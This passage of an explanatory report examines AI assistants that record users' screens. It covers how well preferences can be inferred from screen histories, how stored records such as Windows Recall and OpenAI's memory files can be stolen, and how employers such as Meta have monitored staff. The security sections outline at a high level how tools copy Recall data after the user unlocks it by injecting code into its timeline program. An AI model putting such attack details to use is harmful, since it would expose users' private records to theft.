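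The best model had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of giving a higher risk score to a randomly chosen moment with suicidal thoughts than to one without them. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Much of the model's performance came from identifying which participants often had such thoughts. The median AUC for distinguishing a single person's worse moments from their better ones was 0.70, which is clearly better than guessing but would still produce many false alarms.

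When the researchers trained the model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half, the AUC fell to about 0.50. A much simpler method, searching the screen text for crisis-related words, reached 0.62. Jacobucci and colleagues caution that about 35 people may have been too few for the model to learn signs that everyone shares. But the failure fits the Screenome results, in which the same habit went with different moods in different people. The successful models had also learned from weeks of each participant's own answers about how they felt. GUM has no such answers unless its user supplies them, and an assistant with only screen history has none.

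## Why is seeing something on a screen weak evidence of wanting it?

Much of what appears on a person's screen comes from other people, so a system that learns from the screen can mistake the aims of an advertiser, a colleague or a scammer for the user's own. In its email trial, GUM inferred from a phishing email that one participant had an interest they didn't have, and gave the inference fairly high confidence. The participant told Shaikh and colleagues that it "wasn't accurate at all".

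The trial used inboxes instead of screens, but such an email also appears on the screen when someone opens it. GUM could also make this mistake with an honest message, because it treated messages addressed to a person as information about that person. This is often right, since airlines mostly send points offers to people who fly, but it fails when the sender knows nothing about the recipient. Some participants' GUMs also focused too heavily on one hobby or a recent purchase, and one person objected that the emails in the account were "not representative of my life".

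### How things get onto a screen

Suppose the person with the funding proposal has an ordinary morning. A news site shows them an advertisement for flats in Lisbon. Tom sends a link to a hotel he may book for himself. Their manager wants a comparison of accounting programs, so they look up several. They order jasmine tea for a sister's birthday, read about a cult out of curiosity, and read a long post by a politician they can't stand. Football results they opened on Monday to settle an argument between colleagues are still visible beside the draft. The record of the morning will include all of this, and the person may want none of it.

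Assigned work is especially easy to misread as something a person wants, because people do it often and with care. Sapkota and colleagues describe how Tempo grouped some of their lead author's Slack notifications under an activity about engaging with the lab community, and linked that activity to a striving to build social capital and professional visibility. The notifications were actually about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper, administrative work that the author did with no thought of building a community.

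How to interpret an errand depends a lot on whether the record states who it is for. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests this with a user who has told an assistant about a new liking for jasmine tea. In one version, the user buys more and loves it. In the other, the user buys it as a birthday present for a sister. All ten gift memories that the researchers inspected correctly mentioned the sister, but the user had explicitly said the tea was a gift. An order page may show only the tea, the price and an address. Someone who buys a gift may also like it themselves. The test's scoring rejected any memory that presented the tea as the user's interest, even though the user had earlier said they liked it. The paper acknowledges that a faithful memory could contain both facts.

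Software also has trouble keeping track of who wrote something. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested three memory systems on other people's messages, and they attributed more than nine in ten of the resulting entries to their own user. An assistant's own suggestions can cause the same confusion. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The user never took up the idea, but the memory recorded it as their preference. In another case, the assistant had offered to book campsites automatically whenever one became free. When the researchers added this offer to memory without noting that the user had not accepted it, all three agents they tested made a booking.

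The football page raises a different problem because the user isn't looking at it. Typing triggers GUM's screenshots, so an hour of work on the proposal could produce many images with football results at the edge. A page that appears in every image can easily look important, even with the prompt's instruction to score conservatively.

### What one sighting is worth

Bayes' rule, which Lumière used to guess users' goals, can measure how much seeing something on a screen should count as evidence of wanting it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is planning to move to Lisbon. Flats there appear on their screen in 60% of weeks if they are planning to move, and in 15% of weeks if they aren't, through advertisements, friends' links or idle browsing.

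Among 2,000 such people, 100 are planning a move, and 60 of those will have flats on their screens this week. Another 285 of the 1,900 who aren't planning a move will too. That makes 345 people with flats on their screens, of whom 60, or about 17%, are planning to move. Seeing flats on someone's screen is some evidence, since it more than triples the chance that they are planning a move, but they are still nearly five times as likely not to be planning one.

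It is easier to add further evidence by using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | plan) / P(evidence | no plan)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. For the sighting, the ratio is 60/15 = 4, so the new odds are 4 to 19, again about 17%.

Now suppose the person writes to a letting agent in Lisbon to arrange a viewing. If people with the plan do this in 20% of weeks and everyone else does it in 0.5%, the ratio is 40.

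| Evidence | Combined ratio | Chance of planning a move |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 5% |
| One sighting of a flat | 4 | 17% |
| The same advertisement three times, counted as independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 77% |
| One sighting, then a letter to an agent | 4 × 40 = 160 | 89% |

The 77% figure is wrong because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each sighting is separate evidence, and advertisers often show the same person the same advertisement repeatedly. After the first sighting, repeats are about as likely whether or not the person plans to move, so their ratio is close to 1 and the correct answer stays near 17%. GUM avoids this mistake only if its language model recognizes that several observations have one cause. The model became fully confident about the ice cream habit after two episodes, which suggests that it can give too much weight to repetition.

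AI agents also often read too much into a single signal. In *FinPerMA* (2026), a test of how well agents remember their users, this was the second most common type of error, after generic answers that didn't use memory.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. A 5% chance of moving to Lisbon is high for most people. If it is 0.5%, the sighting and the letter together raise it to only about 45%. When a system outputs "User is planning a move to Lisbon" with a confidence of 0.8, the user can't see what starting probability it assumed, or whether it assumed one at all.

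### One behaviour fits many goals

The Lisbon example is simple because there are only two possibilities and the plan is a matter of fact, but goals are harder to infer. Sapkota and colleagues imagine someone who researches an unfamiliar city, uses a spreadsheet to work out whether they can afford to move there, and messages their partner about schools. They may want to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where they no longer belong. The searches, spreadsheet and messages could be identical in both cases. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models can't always settle such cases.

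Lapses make it even harder to infer what people want from what is on their screens. Shaikh and colleagues worry that an accurate user model could help someone indulge, for example by cancelling meetings with an adviser to make time for ice cream. In a joking footnote, they report disagreeing about this. The advisers are productive and would benefit from an accurate model, while the lead author thinks his real self would enjoy procrastinating. They disagree about whether the ice cream is something he wants or a failure to do what he wants, even though they agree about what he does.

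Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't answer this kind of question. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and lapses. The resulting behaviour is called the policy, π:

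*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer the wants *R* behind it. This is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name the first one. Any answer is possible, because some second number always completes the sum. Similarly, any set of wants is compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner that ignores *R* and always outputs π would produce it.

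Here are four explanations of the ice cream habit, each of which fits the behaviour perfectly:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To finish the paper, with an occasional break | Sensibly, except that recipe videos tempt him away |
| Whatever he is doing at each moment | He always does what he wants most just then |
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine regardless of his wants |
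| To avoid whatever he is doing at each moment | He always does what he wants least |

Only the first explanation describes a plausible person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that using Occam's razor to choose the simplest explanation would favour the other three. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The three strange explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while the sensible one also has to specify how strongly each distraction tempts him, when, and by how much this departs from what he wants.

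Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any set of wants as *p* would respond to the reverse of those wants. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same behaviour as *p* applied to *R*, and the extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. An assistant that relied on simplicity would have no reason to prefer "he wants to finish the paper" to "he wants not to finish it".

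Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are about as simple as any, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. They support the conjecture with evidence of how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The proof that any wants can fit any behaviour doesn't depend on this conjecture.

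Their poker example is less artificial than the table. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. She makes the same call whether she wants to win or lose.

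### Assumptions that make inference possible

People infer each other's wishes every day despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Someone who assumes that students generally want to finish their papers can immediately rule out most of the strange explanations.

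Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who build systems that infer wants from behaviour, state such assumptions mathematically. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they sometimes choose badly but choose better options more often. In its usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value). If the lead author opens a recipe three times as often as his draft, this implies that the recipe is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more to him than the draft. That answer is wrong if the recipes are a lapse, because the method counts every lapse as further evidence that he wants ice cream. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead this method.

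A researcher could also include lapses in the model. Many people prefer a small pleasure now to a larger one tomorrow, but would choose the larger one if both were delayed by a month. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the behaviour of people who weigh the future in this and similar ways generally still doesn't reveal enough about their wants to identify the best course of action for them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a wider analysis, derives exactly how much ambiguity remains under several popular assumptions about behaviour, and how wrong each assumption can be before the inference fails.

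Participants judged most of GUM's and Tempo's statements to be true. This may be partly because a language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of the assumptions people share. But when the record fits several goals, the model chooses between them using assumptions about people in general. The system built by Zhao and colleagues wrongly concluded that one participant turned to social media or booked personal appointments when she felt pressure at work. They attribute the mistake to reading too much into things she did unconsciously. Someone can spend ten minutes on Instagram out of routine, regardless of what they want, even though routine would be a strange explanation for everything they do.

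### When people click on what they say they don't want

News apps and social networks have tried for years to infer what people want from their behaviour, with far more people than any study of screen histories has had. Their experience is useful here because they often keep separate records of what they offered people, what people opened, and what people said they liked.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app that had recommended about 95,000 articles. Of the 11,440 clicks that could be compared with a list of recommendations from the same day, about 1,300 (11.3%) were on an article in the list, when chance would have produced about 9.1%. That is about one click for every 70 recommendations, but it isn't a true rate of clicks per sighting because the logs don't show which recommendations reached the screen. Most people found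 their articles elsewhere in the app, mainly among the headlines.

The app also recommended a wider range of news than people opened. The largest news category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks, so a system that treated every recommendation as an interest would attribute much broader tastes to readers than their clicks suggest. Part of this difference arises because each user had far fewer clicks than recommendations, but clicks were still somewhat more concentrated after Park adjusted for that.

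The readers' stated interests were informative but incomplete. For 77% of users, the category they opened most was among the ones they had said they liked, but this would have been true of 62% if the stated interests had been shuffled among users at random. Even a click shows only that someone opened an article, since the app didn't record whether they read it.

On social media, a difference between what people do and what they say they want can affect what they see next. In 2023, Twitter chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gave people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and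 the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher than those in a plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed considerably more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that people preferred the algorithm's tweets, including the political ones.

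These effects are small, and the result for all tweets suggests that engagement does contain some information about what people want. The study also compares two rankings rather than each person's clicks with their own answers. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) makes that second comparison. Young adults get one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They also divide ten coins among the kinds of post they would like to see. The researchers record a gap when someone engages with low-quality news but gives that kind of content one coin or none. That person could have clicked out of curiosity, boredom or annoyance, and the click doesn't show which.

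### How much better evidence helps

Screen histories contain much more than exposure, because they also include what people type, search for, replay and send. One participant in the Gumbo trial watched other people play games on the streaming site Twitch. According to Shaikh and colleagues, Gumbo inferred which game characters he cared about from where and for how long he paused, and which parts he replayed. A list of the videos that had been on his screen would have been much less useful for this. Gumbo then suggested other streamers who played the same characters, and he went on to watch some of them.

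Actions are better evidence because they rule out some of the innocent explanations. An unattended window can't explain a letter to a letting agent, for example, but the user may be writing on someone else's behalf. Suppose the user's daughter is moving to Lisbon and the user is helping her. Flats appear on the screen in 60% of weeks whether or not the user also plans to move, so seeing them has a ratio of 1. If the user writes to agents in 10% of weeks for the daughter's sake, and in 20% if planning to move as well, the letter has a ratio of 2. Together, the sighting and the letter raise the chance that the user plans to move from 5% to about 10%, instead of 89%. How much the same letter raises that chance therefore depends on whether the user is helping the daughter, which the record may not show.

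Dislike can also lead people to act deliberately. An angry reply to a politician takes more effort than most things people do on a social network, but an algorithm that counts replies as interest will respond to it by showing them similar posts.

A longer record helps rule out coincidence. If flats turned up independently in five separate weeks, the chance of a planned move would rise above 98%. A long record can also show connections in a person's behaviour that they haven't noticed. Zhao and colleagues describe a participant who knew he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and his peers' salaries, but hadn't linked the three. Their system inferred that he often judged himself by external measures.

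A longer screen history doesn't help when two explanations predict the same record. Five weeks of looking at flats is what one would expect from someone who wants to move, but also from a parent whose daughter is moving. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is more than any screen history could contain.

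Under ordinary assumptions about people, a change of circumstances can be better evidence of what someone wants than another month of the same behaviour. If someone's apartment searches stop on the day their daughter signs a lease, the searches were probably for her. Similarly, Alice's motives in a card game would become clearer in a hand where she could see Bob's cards. A long record is more likely to include such changes, but the software has to detect them and infer why they matter.

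Another argument for watching people is that they are bad at reporting their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Some participants in the Tempo trial recognised goals they had never put into words. One said that a reduced version of Tempo described them in terms they would never have used, but perhaps should.

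This is a good reason to check what people say against what they do, but behaviour doesn't prove what they want. Someone who says they want to exercise and never does may be fooling themselves, or may want to exercise and keep failing, and the record fits both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean someone wanted to fail.

Stated wishes have biases of their own, too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user had said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan. But this was mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. (They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger supply might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.)

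The assistant could also ask the user. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that GUM could ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, which might well have caught the phishing email. Asking can also reveal things that no record contains. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), an economics paper, points out that researchers can ask people about situations that have never arisen, but can observe only choices people have actually faced. It also acknowledges the familiar drawback that people often don't do what they say they will.

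A person's answer about what they want is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. Giving more weight to "I want to finish the paper" than to an hour of recipe videos is a normative assumption, but it is sensible for most purposes and at least gives the person a say.

Asking the user settles some questions more easily than others. The user almost certainly knows the answer to "Is the flat for you?" and can give it in a few seconds. Questions about deeper aims are harder. A participant in the Tempo trial could tell that a striving was wrong but admitted, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to offer a few alternatives to choose from. That would make answering easier, but the participant would then be choosing from goals the software had generated.

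## How well is the stored record protected from thieves and other programs?

A screen history can be useful to a thief even if the assistant has misunderstood the user. In the funding proposal example, the record contains Priya's name, the draft's title and the time when she and the user discussed it. Recall now encrypts its record well, but a malicious program in the user's account can still copy the contents once the user has unlocked them. OpenAI's memory files have no encryption of their own, so the same program could read them at any time.

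A screen history is most likely to be stolen by an infostealer, a type of malware that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable data and sends them to a criminal. People often install one by accident, for example with a pirated game. It then runs with the user's permissions, which usually let it open their documents. A screen history therefore needs some protection beyond ordinary file permissions.

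### The readable database of 2024

The version of Recall that Microsoft announced in May 2024 had no such protection. It ran OCR on each screenshot and saved the text in an SQLite database, a common format that free software can open. The database stayed on the user's computer, but the software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that malware could get a huge amount of valuable information by targeting one file.

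In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont describes running the unreleased Recall software on a computer without the required AI chip. He then tested it with an ordinary infostealer. Microsoft Defender detected the infostealer, but only after it had sent data out of the computer, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

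Infostealers such as Redline were already taking passwords saved in browsers. Beaumont warned that they could now take everything a person had typed and viewed in the last three months. Victims can change stolen passwords, but they have no comparable remedy for stolen emails and private messages.

In June 2024, Alexander Hagenah released TotalRecall, a tool that copied everything out of the Recall database and displayed it. The tool didn't have to break any protection. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows’ New Recall*, a WIRED article. He wanted to show what was possible and push Microsoft to change Recall before releasing it. GeekWire dates the tool to April 2025, when the rebuilt Recall came out, but Hagenah wrote it for the earlier version.

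### What Microsoft rebuilt

Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the storage. Its first promise, in the June 2024 *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, was that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* gave a fuller description in September 2024.

Recall is now opt-in and encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the computer, protects these keys and ties them to that machine. Recall also ties them to the user's Windows Hello sign-in. Vivian Voss notes that a thief who removes the disk therefore can't decrypt the snapshots.

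Recall decrypts the stored record inside an enclave, an area of memory that the computer keeps separate from the rest of Windows. Even an administrator, or malware that has taken over the core of Windows, shouldn't be able to look inside. When the user searches for a blue slide from last week's meeting, the enclave runs the search and releases only the results. The lists of numbers that Recall uses to search by meaning could also reveal private information, so Recall protects them the same way.

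The user's authorisation expires after a time, and Recall limits how quickly anyone can send it requests. Microsoft's attack specialists spent months reviewing and testing the design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

A program that copied the stored files, as TotalRecall did, would now get only encrypted data. But the sign-in is weaker than the encryption. According to Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025), Recall requires a face or fingerprint at setup but afterwards accepts a PIN, which someone nearby might see or guess.

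GeekWire reports that on 14 April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged the university's Windows administrators to disable Recall, calling its security, legal and privacy problems "substantial and unacceptable".

### After the user unlocks it

Recall encrypts its stored snapshots, but to show one to the user, it has to decrypt it and pass it out of the enclave to the program that draws the timeline on the screen. Encrypting the stored data doesn't protect that readable copy. In 2024, David Weston, a Microsoft vice president responsible for security, told Windows Central that "anything sensitive is always encrypted", which can be true only of data in storage.

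Microsoft designed the system with the timeline program outside the enclave, and its 2024 description classes that program as "untrusted". The company added protection for the background service that handles search results, and relied on time and request limits to reduce how much an attacker could extract.

In April 2026, Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, which copies Recall's data after Recall decrypts it for the user. The tool runs in an ordinary user account and waits for the user to unlock Recall. It then injects code into the timeline program, which lacks safeguards against this, and collects the screenshots, the recognised text, and details such as times and window titles. It doesn't break the encryption, although TechSpot described it in a headline as a tool that decrypts Recall's data. Hagenah considers the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid".

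According to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* (2026), Hagenah found that the copying could continue after the user closed Recall, and that it covered old snapshots as well as new ones. Opening Recall once could therefore expose months of activity.

He also found that a program could get the most recent screenshot and some of the accompanying details, or delete the whole record, without waiting for the user to sign in. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* notes that deletion could hamper a forensic investigation. An investigator might otherwise use the snapshots to work out what an intruder had done.

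The BL:UF reports that Beaumont confirmed the method himself and that it set off no alerts from antivirus or other security software. By contrast, Defender detected the infostealer in his 2024 test, although it reacted too slowly.

### Is this a flaw?

Hagenah sent Microsoft his findings, including the tool's source code, on 6 March 2026. The company opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April. It concluded that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall", iTnews reports. Weston also said publicly that the access was consistent with the intended protections and that the time and request limits were in place.

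Microsoft has a reasonable argument, because Windows generally treats a program that the user starts as acting for the user, and Hagenah's tool gets only material that the user has permission to see. Malware in the same position could also do plenty of harm without Recall, for instance by taking its own screenshots after it infects the computer. But Recall can also give it a record of the months before the infection.

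Hagenah answered, according to PC Gamer, that "the vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early". The 2024 description partly supports him, because Microsoft wrote there that the expiring authorisation "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication", and TotalRecall Reloaded rides along in just this way. Microsoft can reply that "restricts" never meant "prevents", and that it had openly labelled the timeline program untrusted. But a customer who read that the record unlocks only with their face would probably have expected stronger protection.

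Microsoft has little reason to fix something it considers correct, and The BL:UF's account of 25 September 2026 mentioned no fix. Hagenah has reported further weaknesses to Microsoft and won't publish the details until Microsoft has dealt with them, so outsiders can't tell how serious they are. Context Vault, which Microsoft began testing in the autumn, would give a thief less to take because it stores only what the user adds. But TechRadar describes it as a separate app, so it doesn't protect snapshots that Recall has already saved.

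### OpenAI's open files

On the user's Mac, OpenAI protects Computer History's short-lived raw events more strongly than its longer-lasting memory files. Kaspersky explains that another app can open the raw events only with the user's permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* points out that the memory files are unencrypted, so any program running under the same Mac account could read them.

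Chronicle stored its memory files in the same way. OpenAI warned users that other programs could open these files and the temporary screen captures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* contrasts this with Recall, which encrypts its database and requires users to sign in.

The main argument for plain text is that users can see what the assistant has stored. In any text editor, they can correct a mistaken line such as "Priya is a close colleague", or delete a note about a medical appointment and keep the rest, without relying on OpenAI to provide a button for it. Apple's FileVault can also encrypt a Mac's whole disk, which protects the files if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off.

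Yet OpenAI has encrypted local data before. In 2024, the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito wondered why the ChatGPT app for Mac didn't use Apple's sandbox, which separates an app's data from other programs, and found that the app was saving conversations as plain text. He wrote a small app, "ChatGPTStealer", to show how easily another program could load them, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024). OpenAI then released an update that encrypted the stored chats, according to Peters's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Mac app was storing conversations in plain text*.

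People read their chats in the ChatGPT app, while OpenAI expects them to open the memory files directly. But the app already has a timeline where users can read and delete Computer History entries, so they could inspect the record even if the files weren't open to every program. OpenAI could keep the files in the protected storage it uses for the raw events, though users would lose some of the convenience of editing them with other software.

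FileVault doesn't protect against an infostealer, because once the user signs in, the Mac makes the disk readable to the programs they run, including malicious ones. The table compares the two designs in three situations.

| Situation | Recall's snapshots | OpenAI's memory files |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a laptop that is switched off | Disk encryption protects them, and so does Recall's own encryption | Disk encryption protects them if the user has turned it on |
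| Malware runs, but the user hasn't unlocked Recall | It can get the latest screenshot and some details, or delete the record | It can read all the files |
| Malware runs, and the user unlocks Recall | It can copy old and new snapshots | It can read all the files |

Recall's second layer is useful even if a laptop is stolen, because disk encryption can fail. *Windows 11’s June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Microsoft repaired a flaw in BitLocker, the Windows counterpart of FileVault, that gave full access to files. A thief who used the flaw on a Recall computer should still have needed Recall's own keys to read its data. A similar flaw in FileVault would leave the memory files on a Mac unprotected.

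The BL:UF raises a related worry about companies that sell or recycle old laptops, since their usual certificates of data destruction don't specifically cover the Recall database. This risk seems minor by comparison. Wiping the whole disk also removes the database, and an unwiped disk is of little use without the original computer's security chip. But memory files on an unwiped Mac without FileVault would be readable immediately.

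### Why a summary can be worth more than the pictures

Recall's snapshots contain far more than OpenAI's memory files, but that doesn't always make them more useful to a thief. At the MacStories rate of up to 33,000 words a day, a month of working days would produce about 4 megabytes of text. An infostealer could send that over a connection of 10 megabits per second in about three seconds. Recall can fill 75 gigabytes on a 512-gigabyte disk, which would take almost 17 hours to send over the same connection. (A thief could take only Recall's recognised text, which is much smaller.)

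Memory files are also easier for a thief to understand than snapshots. Even as text, a day of snapshots repeats the same menus and half-finished paragraphs, while a memory file records who the user wrote to and what about. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes warns that the files could give infostealers a ready-made map of someone's workday, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*.

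A sample file in Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History*, records that a programmer spent about 22 minutes editing a file concerned with login tokens, mostly within one named function, then ran some tests and opened a numbered proposal for a code change. Someone planning to attack the programmer's employer would learn which part of the code handles logins and who is working on it. A filter that looked for passwords would not remove any of this information.

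Kaspersky warns that the files probably contain enough detail for a fraudster to write a convincing urgent email that appears to come from the victim's boss. Such emails often fail because they are vague. A message that appeared to come from Priya, named the funding proposal and mentioned that morning's conversation would be much harder to recognise as fake. The file could also help a thief deceive Priya, who never agreed to the recording and may not know about it. Even if she had set her messages to disappear, the file could still contain a summary of them.

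For other crimes, the snapshots would be more useful than the summaries. A blackmailer would want the original message or photograph, because a summary proves very little when the software could have made it up. A snapshot may also show a bank balance that is missing from the summary.

A ready-made summary may also become less of an advantage to thieves, because they can have a language model write the same kind of account from stolen text. Doing so takes some time and money, which matters most to criminals who infect thousands of computers and have to decide which victims deserve attention. OpenAI's files save them that work because the summaries have already been written and paid for through the victim's own subscription.

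### Demonstrations, forecasts and thefts

Researchers have demonstrated several of these attacks. Beaumont extracted data from the 2024 version of Recall with existing malware, and Hagenah extracted the record from both that version and the redesigned one. Pereira Vieito showed that another program could read the ChatGPT app's stored chats, and the journalist Jay Peters repeated this on his own computer. These tests were meant to expose weaknesses, and they don't measure how often criminals carry out such attacks.

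OpenAI states that other programs can open Computer History's memory files. The claim that criminals will collect those files is a prediction. Kaspersky argues that infostealers for Macs have multiplied over the past two years and that their makers quickly add any promising new kind of data to what they steal. This is plausible, and adding one more folder to the list would take very little effort. But Kaspersky and Malwarebytes both sell protection against infostealers, and Kaspersky's article ends by recommending its own.

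The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, is also about what might happen. It lists data breaches among the concerns people have raised but does not describe one.

GeekWire comes closest to reporting a real crime. It states that malicious hackers have already written code that copies Recall's screenshots and sends them to a remote server, but it names no victim or criminal group and refers readers to Beaumont's technical overview for the procedure. Such code, if it exists, would show that some criminals are interested but would not confirm a theft.

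As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal stealing someone's Recall snapshots, Chronicle memories or Computer History files. This is only weak evidence that the records are safe. Few Windows 11 computers can run Recall, and many people who own one that can have probably never turned it on. Computer History is less than four months old, works only on Macs and requires a paid plan, so criminals have had few targets and little time.

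A theft could also go unnoticed. Copying a text file leaves the original in place, and the method Beaumont checked on Recall triggered no alert. An infostealer could take the memory files as part of a large batch of a user's files, and the victim might never learn that they were included.

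## How could employers, families, companies and states use the record to watch people?

An employer may own the computer that holds the record, a partner may know the password, and a court can order the user to hand over the contents, so they may not need to break in as a thief would. The company that makes the assistant may receive part of the record anyway. The best-documented example of this kind of surveillance so far is Meta's recording of its own staff in 2026.

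### Employers

At work, both Recall and Computer History require an administrator to allow the feature and the employee to turn it on. Microsoft says administrators can also limit how long Recall keeps snapshots, and can exclude particular apps and documents labelled "Highly Confidential", such as a spreadsheet of salaries. None of these controls lets a manager browse an employee's timeline, and according to Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots*, an administrator can't start an export on an employee's behalf.

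Agreeing to the recording doesn't give an employee control over who reads it. Any program on the employee's Mac account can open OpenAI's memory files, and on a work computer that may include software the employer installed. Parts of the record can also reach the employer through chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, members can lock a conversation behind a PIN, but it stays in the message logs available for the organisation's compliance checks. If an employee asks ChatGPT what they did on Tuesday, the answer would presumably be in those logs too.

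An employer who read a month of an employee's memory files would learn whom the employee talked to, how long a funding proposal took, and whether the employee looked at job advertisements between tasks. There seems to be no public case of an employer doing this with Recall or Computer History.

Roytburg (2026) reported on 21 April that Meta was installing software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta didn't ask employees to opt in to the programme, which it called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). It wanted the data to train AI models, which it considered good at coding but still poor at simple tasks like choosing from a dropdown menu. The software ran across hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn and Slack, according to an analysis by RTÉ. MCI collected much the same material as a screen history, but Meta held the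 record and employees got no memory aid from it.

NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Staff could also ask to leave the programme, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*.

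Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a worried security engineer that the data was "tightly controlled". Later in June, another engineer discovered that people across the company could open the data, including records of private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the pause on 22 June. A spokesperson said Meta had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data, according to the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

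The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026). Meta said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. The company hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data. NDTV reports that a manager said in July that the latest models had not used the data, while Bosworth told a staff meeting that it had been more useful than expected.

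Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said in April that the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess performance, according to Pakistan Today (2026). But in a lawsuit filed in July, a group of laid-off employees claims that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly using keystroke and activity data, figures on each person's AI use, and performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms, Fortune (2026) reports. They also claim that the monitoring programme Meta later announced as MCI captured email, messages and browser history, and sometimes voice, video and location, according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*.

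These are allegations, and the timing leaves some doubt about MCI's role. If the recording began only when Meta announced it in April, the company had a few weeks of data before it said in May that it would lay off about 8,000 people. But the employees raise a problem that any activity score would have. Someone on medical or family leave types nothing, so a score based on typing will rank them low. It would also lower the rank of someone who settles a budget by phone or corrects a proposal on paper, though by less.

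### Partners and relatives

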